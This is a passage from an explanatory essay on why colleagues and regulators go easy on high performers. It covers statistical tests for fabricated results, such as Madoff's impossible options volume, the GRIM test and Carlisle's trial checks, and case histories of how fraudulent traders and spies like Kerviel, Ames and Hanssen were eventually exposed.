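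The students did not notice that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings, and most of those asked said it had not. Those who saw the cold version thought instead that his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less. If managers are similar, asking them whether a trader's profits have affected their view of his honesty will not reveal much. It would be safer to have somebody who doesn't know the profits review his conduct.

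The experiment varied the instructor's warmth, not job performance, and nobody rated the instructor's honesty, so it does not show how much a good sales record improves a person's reputation for honesty. But it was a demanding test, because the students could see and hear everything they were rating. A manager rarely sees direct evidence of an employee's honesty and has to guess, which leaves more room for a general impression to influence the judgement.

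Leniency may also depend on the quality of the evidence. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students gave an essay a higher mark if they thought an attractive woman had written it. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor. A similar effect could weaken oversight, since checkers need to judge a weak explanation on its merits even when it comes from an employee they admire.

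### What colleagues let pass

The social psychologist Edwin Hollander offered a different explanation in 1958. He proposed that people earn "idiosyncrasy credit" with a group by contributing to its goals and following its norms, and can later use this credit to break a norm without punishment. Unlike someone under a halo effect, the group may see the breach clearly. The UBS supervisor knew that Adoboli's desk had exceeded its risk limit when he congratulated the desk on a day's profit, though he also reported the breach.

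Hollander's idea suggests that tolerance runs out, since each breach uses up some credit and a serious one may use up all of it. It also suggests that a newcomer will get less tolerance than a veteran for the same act, even if both are now equally good at the job.

Quade, Greenbaum and Petrenko (2016), in *I don't want to be near you, unless…*, ran three field studies of whether colleagues ostracise people who behave unethically. According to Eckert (2016), in *Supervisors, coworkers tolerate unethical behavior when production is good*, they surveyed 1,040 people, including more than 300 pairs of supervisors and employees. Colleagues were less likely to ostracise unethical employees who performed well, whatever the employee's gender and however ethical the organisation's culture.

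Quade and colleagues think that relationship conflict explains the pattern. An employee who cheats and does poor work makes his coworkers' jobs harder, so they quarrel with him and then avoid him. If he does good work, they have a reason to overlook the cheating. But being ostracised can also make someone perform worse, which would produce a similar pattern. The third study measured people at different times and controlled for their negative moods and the ethical climate around them, which makes this alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

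The misconduct was also fairly minor. KWBU's *Stop Tolerating Unacceptable Behavior*, a radio feature with Quade, gives the examples of taking home a box of tissues and fudging an expense report. People who would still have lunch with a colleague who pads his expenses might well report one who forges invoices. Being left out is also not an official punishment, so a team could stay friendly with a star while auditors investigated him.

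Some colleagues may be less forgiving of a star than of anyone else. *The Risks of Ethical Behavior*, an article from Baylor University's Keller Center, argues that employees don't feel strongly about an unethical coworker they outperform, but mind more when that coworker outperforms them. If so, an organisation should pay attention to complaints from a star's rivals, even though they have an obvious motive. They lose most when he cheats, and they know how hard his results would be to achieve honestly.

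### Productive people who were fired

The economists Michael Housman and Dylan Minor studied more serious misconduct among nearly 60,000 workers at 11 companies (Harvard Gazette, *Beware of those toxic co-workers*, 2015). They defined a "toxic" worker as one fired for harmful conduct, such as theft, fraud, bullying or sexual harassment.

Toxic workers in the study were more likely than others to be high performers, or at least to seem so. Minor suggested that "maybe managers would look the other way" because these workers hit all their productivity numbers. This is a reasonable guess, but the study can't confirm it, because every toxic worker in it had been fired.

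If managers protect productive offenders, a study of fired workers will understate how productive offenders are. Suppose that 50 productive workers and 50 unproductive ones commit the same offence, and that managers fire 40% of the productive ones and 80% of the others. Productive workers would then be 20 of the 60 people fired, or a third, although they were half of the offenders. The high productivity that Housman and Minor found therefore suggests either that managers were not very lenient or that offenders as a group were even more productive than the figures show.

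Keeping a toxic worker because of high output seems to lose a company money. Avoiding one toxic hire saved a company an estimated $12,489, while hiring someone in the top 1% for output saved $5,303. If one figure can simply be subtracted from the other, a worker in both groups would still cost the company about $7,000. This leaves out lawsuits, regulators' fines and the effect of low morale on productivity, as well as very profitable jobs in which one person may bring in millions.

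The study found that people who said rules should always be followed were much more likely to be fired for breaking them than people who said that doing a good job sometimes requires breaking a rule. An employer who relied on these statements would have favoured the riskier group. Tournant's claim that Structured Alpha's managers were "risk managers first" deserved caution for the same reason.

### Financial advisers after misconduct

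Financial advisers are easier to study because the American industry's regulator publishes their disciplinary records, including those of people who kept their jobs. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, followed all roughly 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. Their definition of misconduct included settled customer disputes, regulators' sanctions and dismissals after allegations, but not complaints that an adviser had successfully denied. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct.

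Around half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and firms were more likely to dismiss those who had cost more in damages. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. So about 72 of every 100 offenders stayed in the industry, 50 at the same firm and 22 at a new one. Those who moved typically went to less reputable firms and took a 10% pay cut.

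Honda (2025) reports in *Career Incentives, Risk-Taking, and Sorting Dynamics* that about 16% of advisers leave their firm in an ordinary year, so some of the offenders who left would have done so anyway. About a third of offenders, rather than half, therefore probably lost their jobs because of misconduct.

Leniency was risky for customers, because an adviser who had committed misconduct had an 11% chance of doing so again in the next year, compared with 0.6% for advisers in general. Leniency may still have been profitable for the firm. The median settlement was $40,000, so an 11% chance of another has an expected cost of about $4,400. Even if the average settlement were five times the median, the expected cost would be $22,000, which a successful adviser could easily earn back in fees. This calculation ignores fines and lost customers, but it may explain why some firms hired known offenders.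 Those firms were also less likely to fire people for new misconduct.

None of this shows whether the best advisers got special treatment. Honda examined this by matching disciplinary records for 2000 to 2018 with the annual rankings of top advisers in Barron's, a financial magazine. The data cover about 1.3 million advisers. Honda compared advisers ranked at least once with others who had the same licences and experience and worked at the same firm in the same county and year.

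Future top advisers attracted far more complaints than their peers. Before they were ranked, their yearly chance of a customer dispute that ended without a settlement was 1.5 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.34%. Some of this difference may arise because they had more clients, which Honda did not adjust for. An adviser with five times as many clients would face about five times as many disputes even if he treated each client just as well.

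A settled dispute or a regulator's sanction raised an average adviser's chance of leaving the firm by at least half. Advisers who were later ranked among the top were over 50% less likely than their peers to leave after such an event. When they did change firms, their record reduced their chances of joining a large one by less than their peers' records did. But both advantages largely disappeared once they had been ranked.

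This is puzzling if firms protect their stars, because advisers are most obviously stars after a national magazine has ranked them. One explanation is that firms already knew who their best young advisers were and protected them while they were building their businesses. Another is survivorship bias, since Barron's takes disciplinary records into account and losing a job makes it harder to build the kind of business that gets ranked.

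Suppose 100 equally promising advisers each settle a dispute, and their firms toss a coin to decide who has to leave. Of the 50 who stay, 15 later make the rankings, but only 5 of the 50 who leave do. So 5 of the 20 ranked advisers lost their jobs, or 25%, compared with 50% of the whole group. Future stars would seem to have been half as likely to lose their jobs, although nobody had favoured them.

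The figures for advisers who had already been ranked avoid this problem, and they show little sign of leniency. But they count all departures, including resignations. Among advisers who left, 92% of top advisers had a new job in the industry by the following year, compared with 59% overall. A ranked adviser who left after a dispute may have done so because a competitor made a better offer.

Honda also had to leave employers' own disciplinary actions out of this test, because those always ended in dismissal. If a firm quietly decided not to discipline a star, no action would be recorded. The study therefore provides some evidence about what happens after a customer or regulator has put a problem on file, but less about what happens when a manager keeps a problem from being recorded.

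### Before and after proof

Stars may suffer more than other people once misconduct is established. In *The career effects of scandal* (2017), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger studied scientists who had a paper retracted. After the retraction, citations to these scientists' earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% relative to citations to papers by similar authors who had no retraction. The drop was larger for eminent scientists than for less distinguished ones when the cause was fraud or other misconduct, but eminence made no detectable difference when it was an honest mistake.

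This is good evidence against the idea that fame always protects people, but a bigger loss is not necessarily a harsher judgment. Suppose readers think 95% of a famous scientist's papers are reliable and 70% of an unknown one's. If a fraud makes them think only half of either scientist's papers are reliable, the famous scientist loses 45 percentage points and the unknown one 20, but they end up with the same reputation. Citations also differ from jobs and prison sentences because they depend on many separate readers rather than an institution's decision.

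The same reasoning can explain why a star might get more protection before there is proof. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 0.1% chance that her best trader is dishonest and a 2% chance that an average one is. A vague complaint multiplies the odds by 10, while a forged document multiplies them by 10,000:

| Evidence | Chance that the star is dishonest | Chance that the average trader is dishonest |
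|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2% |
| A vague complaint | 1% | 17% |
| A forged document | 91% | 99.5% |

She would probably investigate the average trader after the complaint and leave the star alone. After seeing the forged document, she would act against either. She applies the same rule to both and doesn't intend to protect anyone. If she thinks the star is 20 times less likely to be dishonest only because his results are good, her mistake is in the top row. Good work may be almost no evidence of loyalty, as with Montes.

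Self-interest can add to this leniency. KI had cited Macchiarini's transplants as research successes, and in 2015 its vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, overruled the investigator and cleared Macchiarini. Hamsten may have believed the surgeon's new documents, and outsiders can't easily tell whether he did or whether clearing him was just convenient. But KI dismissed Macchiarini soon after the television documentary. Bell Labs had attributed early problems with Schön's work to sloppiness, and it fired Schön once an outside committee had found misconduct.

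Those cases fit the idea that organisations protect stars only until there is proof, but they are famous partly because the delay was so long. An organisation that quietly investigated a star after the first complaint and found nothing would not have made the news. The larger studies don't settle the question either, because they mostly start with misconduct that a colleague, customer, employer or journal already knew about, while Kerviel and Crundwell depended on people not looking closely enough to find out.

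A bank could test this by planting identical false discrepancies in the records of its most profitable traders and its average ones, without telling the control staff which were false, and counting how many the staff reported to their superiors. If they reported fewer for the profitable traders, the bank would know that staff were going easier on those traders before anyone had accused them of anything.

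## Can statistics show that performance is too good to be true?

The result of a statistical test doesn't depend on a person's reputation, so testing can help when colleagues are reluctant to question a star. Inspectors at Société Générale used a simple test when they calculated that arbitrage could have earned Kerviel only about €3 million of the €25 million he attributed to it. Other tests check for patterns that are rare in genuine data, or for arithmetically impossible numbers. All of these tests can flag honest people when the assumptions behind them are wrong.

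### Madoff's impossible options

Bernard Madoff was a prominent New York stockbroker and former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market. He also managed money for clients and reported steady gains to them for many years, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when too many clients asked for their money back, and a judge later sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

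Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist at a Boston investment firm, had suspected fraud about nine years earlier, when his employer asked him to copy Madoff's strategy. He told Congress in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (2009) that he became suspicious within five minutes of reading a one-page marketing document.

Madoff called his strategy split-strike conversion. He said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large companies that together tracked the S&P 100 index, and bought puts on the index to limit his losses. He said he helped pay for the puts by selling calls, which give the buyer the right to buy at a fixed price and so limit the seller's gains. Returns from this strategy should rise and fall with the index, but by less.

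Madoff's reported returns hardly resembled the market's. Between January 1993 and March 2000, he reported a loss in 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500 fell in 28. His returns had a correlation of 0.06 with the index's, whereas Markopolos expected 0.3 to 0.6. In August 1998, when the S&P 500 fell by 14.6%, Madoff reported a gain of 0.3%.

Suppose the puts had halved Madoff's chance of a losing month, from 32% to 16%. If the months were independent, the chance of three or fewer losing months in 87 would be about 1 in 4,400. Such a record would be strong evidence against an investor chosen at random, but people noticed Madoff because his record was so good. Among several thousand funds, one might have a record like this by chance.

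The size of the options market was better evidence because luck could not explain it. Markopolos set out the calculation in a submission to the SEC, which appears in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001). On 2 May 2000 there were 102,745 call contracts on the S&P 100 outstanding at the Chicago exchange. Each covered $100 times the index, which stood at 776.75:

*102,745 × $100 × 776.75 = $7.98 billion*

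According to the marketing document, Madoff sold calls on the same value of shares as he held. Markopolos thought that $3 billion to $7 billion or more was invested in the strategy, so Madoff would have needed between 38% and 88% of all existing calls. Markopolos concluded that there were not enough options. These figures alone show that he was exaggerating slightly, but other traders would certainly have noticed anyone who held so many. By March 2001 journalists were estimating the fund at more than $12 billion, which would have required more calls than had existed in the whole market the previous May.

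When employees of another investment firm checked their own investment with Madoff, they considered whether he might have traded options privately with banks instead of on an exchange. They decided that he could not have found anyone to take the other side of so many trades.

A feasibility test like this can show that the stated method did not produce the results, but it can't show what did. Markopolos at first thought Madoff might have invented the returns or earned them by front-running, which means trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders. Front-running is illegal, but the profits would have been real. In 2002 Markopolos met with 14 French and Swiss banks and funds that invested in hedge funds, and all of them boasted that Madoff had closed his fund but would still take their money. The operator of a Ponzi scheme always needs more money, whereas a front-runner would not want it,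 because larger trades would reduce his returns and make him easier to catch.

After Madoff confessed, an actuary estimated what his strategy should have earned. Forray (2009), in *The Rat Without a Tail*, noted that the S&P 100 had returned an average of 0.85% a month. Madoff's figures implied that his puts limited any monthly loss to about 0.5%, and such close protection is expensive. By a standard option-pricing formula, the puts and calls together would have cost about 0.5% a month:

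*0.85% − 0.50% = 0.35%*

That is about 4% a year. Madoff reported 0.90% a month, or about 11% a year, more than the index returned. Forray also looked at a real fund that used the strategy. It averaged 0.65% a month, with losses as well as gains, and followed the index much more closely than Madoff's did.

Feasibility tests work only when the agent has described a method, so a manager who says his method is secret gives an outsider much less to check. The tests can also flag a real breakthrough, because testers judge what is possible by what people have done before. That was less of a concern with Madoff, who claimed an unusual result from a common strategy that other professionals had tried.

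### The phone call that the SEC did not make

Checking whether Madoff had traded at all would have been easier than any of this. American brokers keep their shares at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a central depository whose records Madoff couldn't alter. He was the custodian of his clients' investments, so any American shares he had bought for them should have been in his firm's account there.

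The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) compared Madoff's paperwork for a single client fund with the Depository Trust Company's records for 26 January 2005. The paperwork showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies, while the Depository Trust Company's records showed 90,200, most of which probably belonged to his ordinary brokerage business.

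The SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, including three versions of Markopolos's. It carried out three examinations and two investigations. The agency's inspector general, David Kotz, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that staff had never verified the trading with an independent third party, though they had come close several times:

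| Year | What SEC staff did | What they left undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Got DTC records from Madoff | Asking the DTC itself |
| 2003–04 | Drafted a request for trading data to the NASD, the brokers' own regulator | Sending it |
| 2005 | Learned from Barclays that Madoff's account there showed no recent trades | Contacting the Barclays affiliate that also dealt with him |
| 2006 | Learned from the NASD that he had no options positions on a certain date | Asking him or anyone else to explain this |

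Kotz gave several reasons. Staff in the 2004 and 2005 examinations concentrated on front-running, and most had little experience checking investment returns. The Washington team held back its letter because reviewing the data would take too long, and managers then moved the team to another project. The New York examiners thought they might face legal liability if they contacted the funds that invested with Madoff, and they accepted his vague account of how he carried out his trades. The investigators who received Markopolos's most detailed complaint doubted it almost immediately. Kotz found no evidence that personal connections to the Madoff family had influenced the work.

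In 2006 Madoff gave the SEC his DTC account number and expected a call to the depository to expose him the following Monday. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later said, according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*. The SEC never made the call. Madoff had been telling hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured some of them, even though no examiner had tested whether the trades existed.

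### Returns that are too smooth

Investors can also look for suspicious patterns in the returns themselves. One is serial correlation, which means that this month's return helps to predict next month's. It can arise when a manager spreads gains and losses over several months. Suppose that he reports the average of two months' returns:

*reported return = ½ × this month's true return + ½ × last month's true return*

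If the true returns are independent, the reported returns have a serial correlation of 0.5. Their standard deviation is 29% lower than that of the true returns, which raises the Sharpe ratio by 41% even though investors earn nothing extra.

The same pattern appears when nobody is cheating. A fund that owns rarely traded bonds may have to value them from old prices, so a fall in the market reaches its accounts gradually. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge-Fund Returns*, concluded that such assets were the most likely cause of the serial correlation in hedge-fund returns. They estimated that the amount of smoothing in 908 funds varied considerably with the type of fund. Smoothness is therefore more suspicious in a fund that trades large companies' shares, which are repriced every few seconds, than in one that lends to private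 businesses.

Another sign is a shortage of small losses. A manager who has lost 0.1% may be tempted to value an asset slightly higher and report a gain. In *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns*, Bollen and Pool (2009) combined the monthly returns of many funds and found far more small gains than small losses. The gap disappeared in the three months before an audit. It also disappeared when they measured returns over two-month periods, which suggests that funds tended to reverse the small gains soon afterwards.

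Jorion and Schwarz, in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting*, found an innocent explanation for much of this. Hedge funds usually report returns after deducting a performance fee, which they charge on gains but not on losses. A 20% fee turns gains between 0% and 1.25% into reported gains between 0% and 1%, while losses are unchanged. If true returns were spread evenly around zero, funds would report 125 gains of up to 1% for every 100 losses of up to 1%. Funds without these fees showed no such jump at zero until Jorion and Schwarz subtracted hypothetical fees from their returns.

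Adding the fees back eliminated the gap for funds that mainly traded shares. The gap shrank but remained for funds with less liquid assets, perhaps because bond yields rarely fall below zero. Fees don't obviously explain why the gap closed before audits, so some managers may well have been adjusting their figures. But the test combines thousands of returns from many funds, so it can't identify them.

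### First digits and impossible averages

Accountants often test the first digits of the figures in a ledger. According to Benford's law, the proportion of numbers that begin with the digit *d* in many large collections of data is:

*P(d) = log₁₀((d + 1)/d)*

About 30.1% of the numbers should therefore begin with 1, and only 4.6% with 9. For example, a town growing at a steady rate has to double its population to get from 10,000 to 20,000, but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 90,000 to 100,000, so its population begins with 1 for much longer than with 9. People who invent figures tend to use the digits more evenly.

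*Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data* (Crone, 2025) lists the conditions data must meet for Benford's law to apply, including a wide range of values, little rounding and at least 250 observations. Adults' heights in metres don't fit the law because nearly all begin with 1, and a town that charges $45 for most permits will have too many amounts that begin with 4. Even with suitable data, an auditor who uses the usual 5% threshold will flag about 50 of every 1,000 honest ledgers, which creates the same base-rate problem as polygraph screening. Still, several studies have used the law to distinguish fabricated papers from honest ones, so it can be a sensible way to choose which records to examine first.

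The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) needs much less data. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people answered a question on a scale of 1 to 7, in whole numbers, with an average of 3.47. Their answers must add up to a whole number, and the two nearest possibilities are:

*69/20 = 3.45*

*70/20 = 3.50*

If a paper reports that 20 whole-number answers average 3.47, something in it is wrong, because no 20 whole numbers can have that average. Only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur with 20 people, so a randomly mistyped average has an 80% chance of failing this check. The chance falls to 25% with 75 people and to zero with 100 or more.

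In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) applied the test to articles from leading psychology journals. Of the 71 they could test, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles and obtained enough to check nine. All nine contained errors, but most had ordinary causes, such as a misreported number of participants or a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. Brown and Heathers thought there was a strong case for retracting one article, without alleging fraud.

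GRIM is therefore quite good at finding mistakes, but honest researchers make a lot of them. Crone compared retracted psychology articles with similar unretracted ones. GRIM did no better than chance at telling them apart, and neither did a related test of standard deviations or a test of the reported significance levels. Some of the comparison articles may contain undiscovered fraud, but probably not enough to hide a large difference.

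The test can also produce a false alarm when the reader misunderstands the data. If each of the 20 people answered three questions and the researchers averaged all 60 answers, a mean of 3.47 is possible, because 208/60 rounds to 3.47. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute of this kind over experiments on men's responses to women's scent. A critic treated each score as a single answer, but the researchers replied that each score combined two or three answers, which made some of the seemingly impossible averages possible.

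### Groups that match too well

In a randomised medical trial, chance decides which patients receive the treatment. The groups should therefore start out similar in traits such as age and weight, but with small differences. People who invent a trial often make the groups too similar. Schön made a cruder version of this mistake when he reused curves.

Coin tosses show how quickly the evidence can build up. In 100 fair tosses, the chance of getting 49, 50 or 51 heads is about 24%, so reporting such a result once is not suspicious. But the chance of getting ten such results in a row is about 1 in 2 million.

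The Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii published many trials of drugs for nausea after surgery. In 2000 Peter Kranke and two colleagues said in a letter to a journal that his data were "incredibly nice", partly because the number of patients with headaches was so often the same in every group. Fujii kept publishing for more than a decade afterwards.

In 2012 the British anaesthetist John Carlisle analysed 168 of Fujii's trials. For each characteristic, such as age or weight, he calculated how likely it was that chance would produce groups as similar as those reported. He combined the results across trials and found patterns that were very unlikely to have arisen by chance. That year an inquiry by the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists concluded that 172 of Fujii's 212 papers contained fabricated data.

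The weak point of Carlisle's method is that it combines the probabilities as if the characteristics were independent. Taller patients are usually heavier, so two groups that happen to match in height will probably match in weight too. If the characteristics were perfectly correlated, ten matches would be no more surprising than one, and the odds in the coin example would be 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 2 million. Rounding can also make groups look identical, and if an author confuses two measures of spread, the groups can look much too similar or too different.

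Carlisle later applied the method to 5,087 trials. If all had been conducted honestly and the assumptions had held, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have flagged about half a trial on average. One trial that stood out was a large Spanish study of the Mediterranean diet. The researchers found that staff at one site had assigned whole clinics to the same diet instead of assigning each patient separately. The journal retracted the paper in 2018 and published a corrected version with similar conclusions. The test had correctly detected a failure of randomisation in a trial with real patients.

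False data is much easier to detect when the checker can see individual patients' data. In 2021 Carlisle reported on 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. He judged that 44% of those with a spreadsheet of patient data contained false data, compared with 2% of those without one. He had often asked for a spreadsheet because he already had doubts, so the 44% is not a reliable estimate for trials in general. But spreadsheets make it easy to spot copied patient data, which tables of averages hide.

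### The history inside a spreadsheet

A spreadsheet can also contain traces of earlier versions. In 2023 three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada used such traces to question the work of Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor known for her research on dishonesty.

One of the studies, which Gino had published with colleagues in 2012, appeared to show that people cheat less if they sign a form at the top instead of at the bottom. The bloggers noticed that the data seemed to be sorted by experimental group and participant number, except for eight rows. These rows strongly supported the study's conclusion. Excel files record the order in which the program calculates formulas, and this record can preserve a row's old position after someone moves the row. The record in this file indicated that some of the eight rows had come from the other experimental group.

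This is more specific than a statistical oddity because it points to a particular change in one file. An innocent person might still move a row, for instance to correct the record of which form a participant had signed. The traces also don't show who moved it. Gino has denied falsifying data and suggested to Harvard's investigators that research assistants had made errors or that somebody had tampered with her files.

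The investigators did not accept this and held her responsible for misconduct. In August 2023 she sued Harvard and the three bloggers for at least $25 million. A federal judge dismissed her defamation claims in September 2024 but let her breach-of-contract claim against Harvard proceed. In May 2025 Harvard revoked her tenure and dismissed her.

### When fabricators know the tests

Most of these tests depend on fabricators being careless or bad at imitating chance. Someone who knows about GRIM can invent all 20 answers and use a spreadsheet to calculate the average, which will then be possible. Someone who knows about Carlisle's method can generate imaginary patients at random and have a computer divide them into groups. The average ages and weights of the groups will then differ by about as much as they would with real patients.

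AI makes it easier to fabricate convincing data for people who couldn't do it themselves. In 2023 researchers had GPT-4 invent data for a trial of eye surgery, and specialists found too many ages ending in 7 or 8 and no relationship between measurements taken before and after the operation. A current model could write a simulation that avoids both faults. False data can also reach an honest researcher through online surveys. Work published in 2025 showed that an AI program could complete them while passing nearly all the usual checks for automated answers.

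Researchers are also using language models to find the statistics in published papers so that software can test them automatically. This may catch many careless fabricators but will also flag many honest mistakes. And once journals announce which tests they run, a fabricator can run the same software before submitting.

Some tests are harder to evade because passing them means giving up part of the reward. Madoff could have reported the 0.35% a month that his strategy might really have earned, but few investors would have been interested. In Crone's comparison, the best measure was the size of the claimed effect, which was noticeably larger in the retracted papers. A fabricator can avoid suspicion by claiming a small effect, but is then less likely to become famous. But a real discovery may also have a large effect.

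Records held by someone else are even harder to fake. Perfectly simulated trades would not have put any shares in Madoff's account at the DTC, and invented patients will not appear in a hospital's files, however realistic their data. Statistics are most useful for deciding when to ask for those records, since an investigator can't check every trade or patient.

All these tests check for results that a person's stated work could not have produced, so they would not have helped catch a spy like Ana Montes, whose reports were genuine.

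## How were they found out?

Some of the traders, embezzlers and spies were caught when they ran out of money or could no longer explain themselves. Informants, colleagues or investigators working through old records exposed the others. Statistical tests played no part in exposing any of them.

| Person | Approximate time undetected | What exposed the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Leeson | 2½ years | Losses that Barings could no longer fund |
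| Kerviel | 2½ years | A bank that did not recognise trades he had attributed to it |
| Adoboli | 2¾ years | A confession, after an accountant's questions |
| Ames | 9 years | A comparison of his bank deposits with his meetings |
| Iguchi | 11 years | A confession that nobody had asked for |
| Montes | More than 16 years | A colleague's suspicion, matched with an FBI clue |
| Crundwell | 21 years | A bank statement that a colleague opened |
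| Hanssen | 21 years, with gaps | Material from a Russian source |
| Rocha | 42 years | An undercover FBI agent |

The three futures traders each kept up their deception for less than three years, probably because margin calls made it so expensive. Iguchi, by contrast, could raise cash by selling customers' bonds, Crundwell had a steady supply of public money, and a spy needs almost no money to keep up a deception.

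### Losses, a query and a bank statement

By late February 1995, Leeson's losses had grown so large that Barings could not fund the margin he needed. He left Singapore on 23 February, and colleagues going through his records discovered the losses in account 88888. Administrators took over the bank three days later.

Société Générale could still pay what it owed when it caught Kerviel in January 2008. Early that month, its accounting staff were calculating how much its trading partners owed it when they found an enormous exposure to a small German broker, which Kerviel had named as the counterparty to some of his fictitious trades. He then said the real counterparty was a much larger bank and produced an email to support this. On 19 January Société Générale asked the larger bank, which had no record of the trades.

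Kerviel had ended 2007 with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion, so the same enquiry on 2 January 2008 would have uncovered a profit. Between 2 and 18 January he bought €49 billion of index futures, according to Société Générale, and closing that position over the next few days cost the bank €6.4 billion.

Crundwell was also found out through a record she had not prepared, a bank statement that Kathe Swanson requested while Crundwell was away. Swanson and the mayor kept quiet for about six months while the FBI investigated, and Crundwell returned to work unaware that anyone had seen the account.

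### Two confessions

Iguchi confessed although no one had come close to catching him. Adoboli confessed after an accountant at UBS pressed him to explain his trades. On 14 September 2011, he left the office and admitted in an email that some of the trades did not exist. Staff had accepted his excuses in August, so he might have confessed sooner if they had kept asking.

Employers can't rely on this happening. Confessions exposed only about 1% of the frauds in the 2026 study by ACFE.

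### Ames: forty people with access

In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and the FBI lost nearly all their important Soviet sources. Investigators therefore had a known leak and a limited number of people who could have caused it, which routine screening lacks. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) says that only about 40 CIA employees, including Ames, had broad access to the lost cases.

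Such a short list makes an imperfect test much more useful. Suppose that a check of bank accounts finds unexplained money for half of all spies and for 5% of loyal employees:

| People checked | Spies flagged | Loyal people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | 5 | About 500 | 1% |
| 40 people with access, 1 of them a spy | 0.5 on average | About 2 on average | 20% |

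The agencies were slow to use this advantage. They did not investigate jointly until mid-1991, when two CIA officers, an FBI agent and an FBI analyst formed a team. Its members were unsure whether their job was to write a study of the losses or pursue suspects, so they did some of both.

In June 1992 a CIA officer finally wrote to Ames's banks and credit card companies. The replies showed card spending of up to $30,000 a month and hundreds of thousands of dollars passing through his accounts. That August a member of the team compared the dates of the deposits with those of Ames's meetings with a Soviet diplomat in 1985 and 1986, and found that he had usually deposited large sums on the business day after a meeting.

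A pattern like this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose that Ames made large deposits on one business day in 20, and that three meetings were each followed by a large deposit the next day. The probability of this by chance would be (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000. Even if all 40 people on the list had met Soviet diplomats and made large deposits as often as he did, the chance that any of them would match by accident would be only about 1 in 200.

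The records needed for this comparison had existed since 1987 or 1988. Even after the team made the match, its members waited for their final report, which came out in March 1993, about a year late. By then, the FBI squad meant to follow up their leads had mostly disbanded. The FBI formed a new squad, which found incriminating papers in Ames's household rubbish and arrested him in February 1994. He died in January 2026 while serving a life sentence.

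### Hanssen: years spent on the wrong man

The FBI had much more trouble finding the spy in its own ranks. In 1986 it learned that the Soviets had arrested two of its best sources, and it set up a six-agent task force to find out why. As many as 250 people at the Washington field office alone had probably known about the two cases. With so many possible suspects, the task force investigated none, but it still reported in 1987 that it had found no evidence of a current spy in the FBI.

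After Ames's arrest, the FBI looked for a second spy, reportedly even more damaging than he was. It assumed the spy also worked for the CIA and settled on one officer there. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General considered the first choice of suspect understandable but thought the investigators became too committed to it. A long investigation produced no conclusive evidence, yet the FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report naming the officer as a major spy. The report left out the doubts of several senior FBI managers.

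The FBI should have become less confident that the officer was guilty when its search found no proof. If investigators thought there was an even chance that he was guilty, and an 80% chance of finding proof if he was, then finding none should have lowered the probability of guilt to about 17%. Throughout the search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

In spring 1999 Hanssen came across the investigation in the FBI's computer system and within a day learned the name of the suspect, a CIA officer. He said he decided to warn the Russians to "save" the officer. He also needed money and had missed the excitement of spying, so saving the officer was probably not his main reason for contacting them again.

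The FBI reportedly paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for material from the KGB's file on its anonymous American source. The material included a recording of the spy's voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints. FBI agents expected to hear the CIA officer they suspected, but the voice was Hanssen's. Late in 2000 the FBI lured him back to headquarters, where it could watch him, by offering him a senior post. It arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before his compulsory retirement, after he had left a package for the Russians.

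The FBI identified Hanssen through a Russian source while prosecutors were reviewing the case against a CIA officer. Without that source, Hanssen might well have retired undetected, and the CIA officer might have faced charges.

### Montes and Rocha: a travel list and a false contact

By 1998 the FBI knew that Cuba had an agent in the American government, but not who the agent was or where they worked. The DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005) says that early opinion again placed the agent in the CIA. One important clue was that the agent had travelled to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but the military had routinely destroyed the relevant flight records after six months, and the lead went nowhere. FBI agents were going through possible employers one at a time and had not yet reached the Defense Department.

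Scott Carmichael, a counterintelligence officer at the DIA, questioned Montes in 1996 after a coworker reported her. According to CNN (2016), he came away feeling that she was hiding something. Four years later, he first heard that the FBI was searching for an unidentified agent who had traveled to Guantánamo. He looked up which DIA employees had visited the base at the right time and recognized Montes's name.

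Each clue was weak evidence by itself. Plenty of loyal employees had visited Guantánamo, and Carmichael's own inquiry in 1996 had supported Montes's account. Together the clues justified a proper investigation, but they were connected only because the same man happened to have both. The inspectors titled this part of their account "Serendipity". They blamed the long delay partly on rivalry between agencies and a reluctance to share information.

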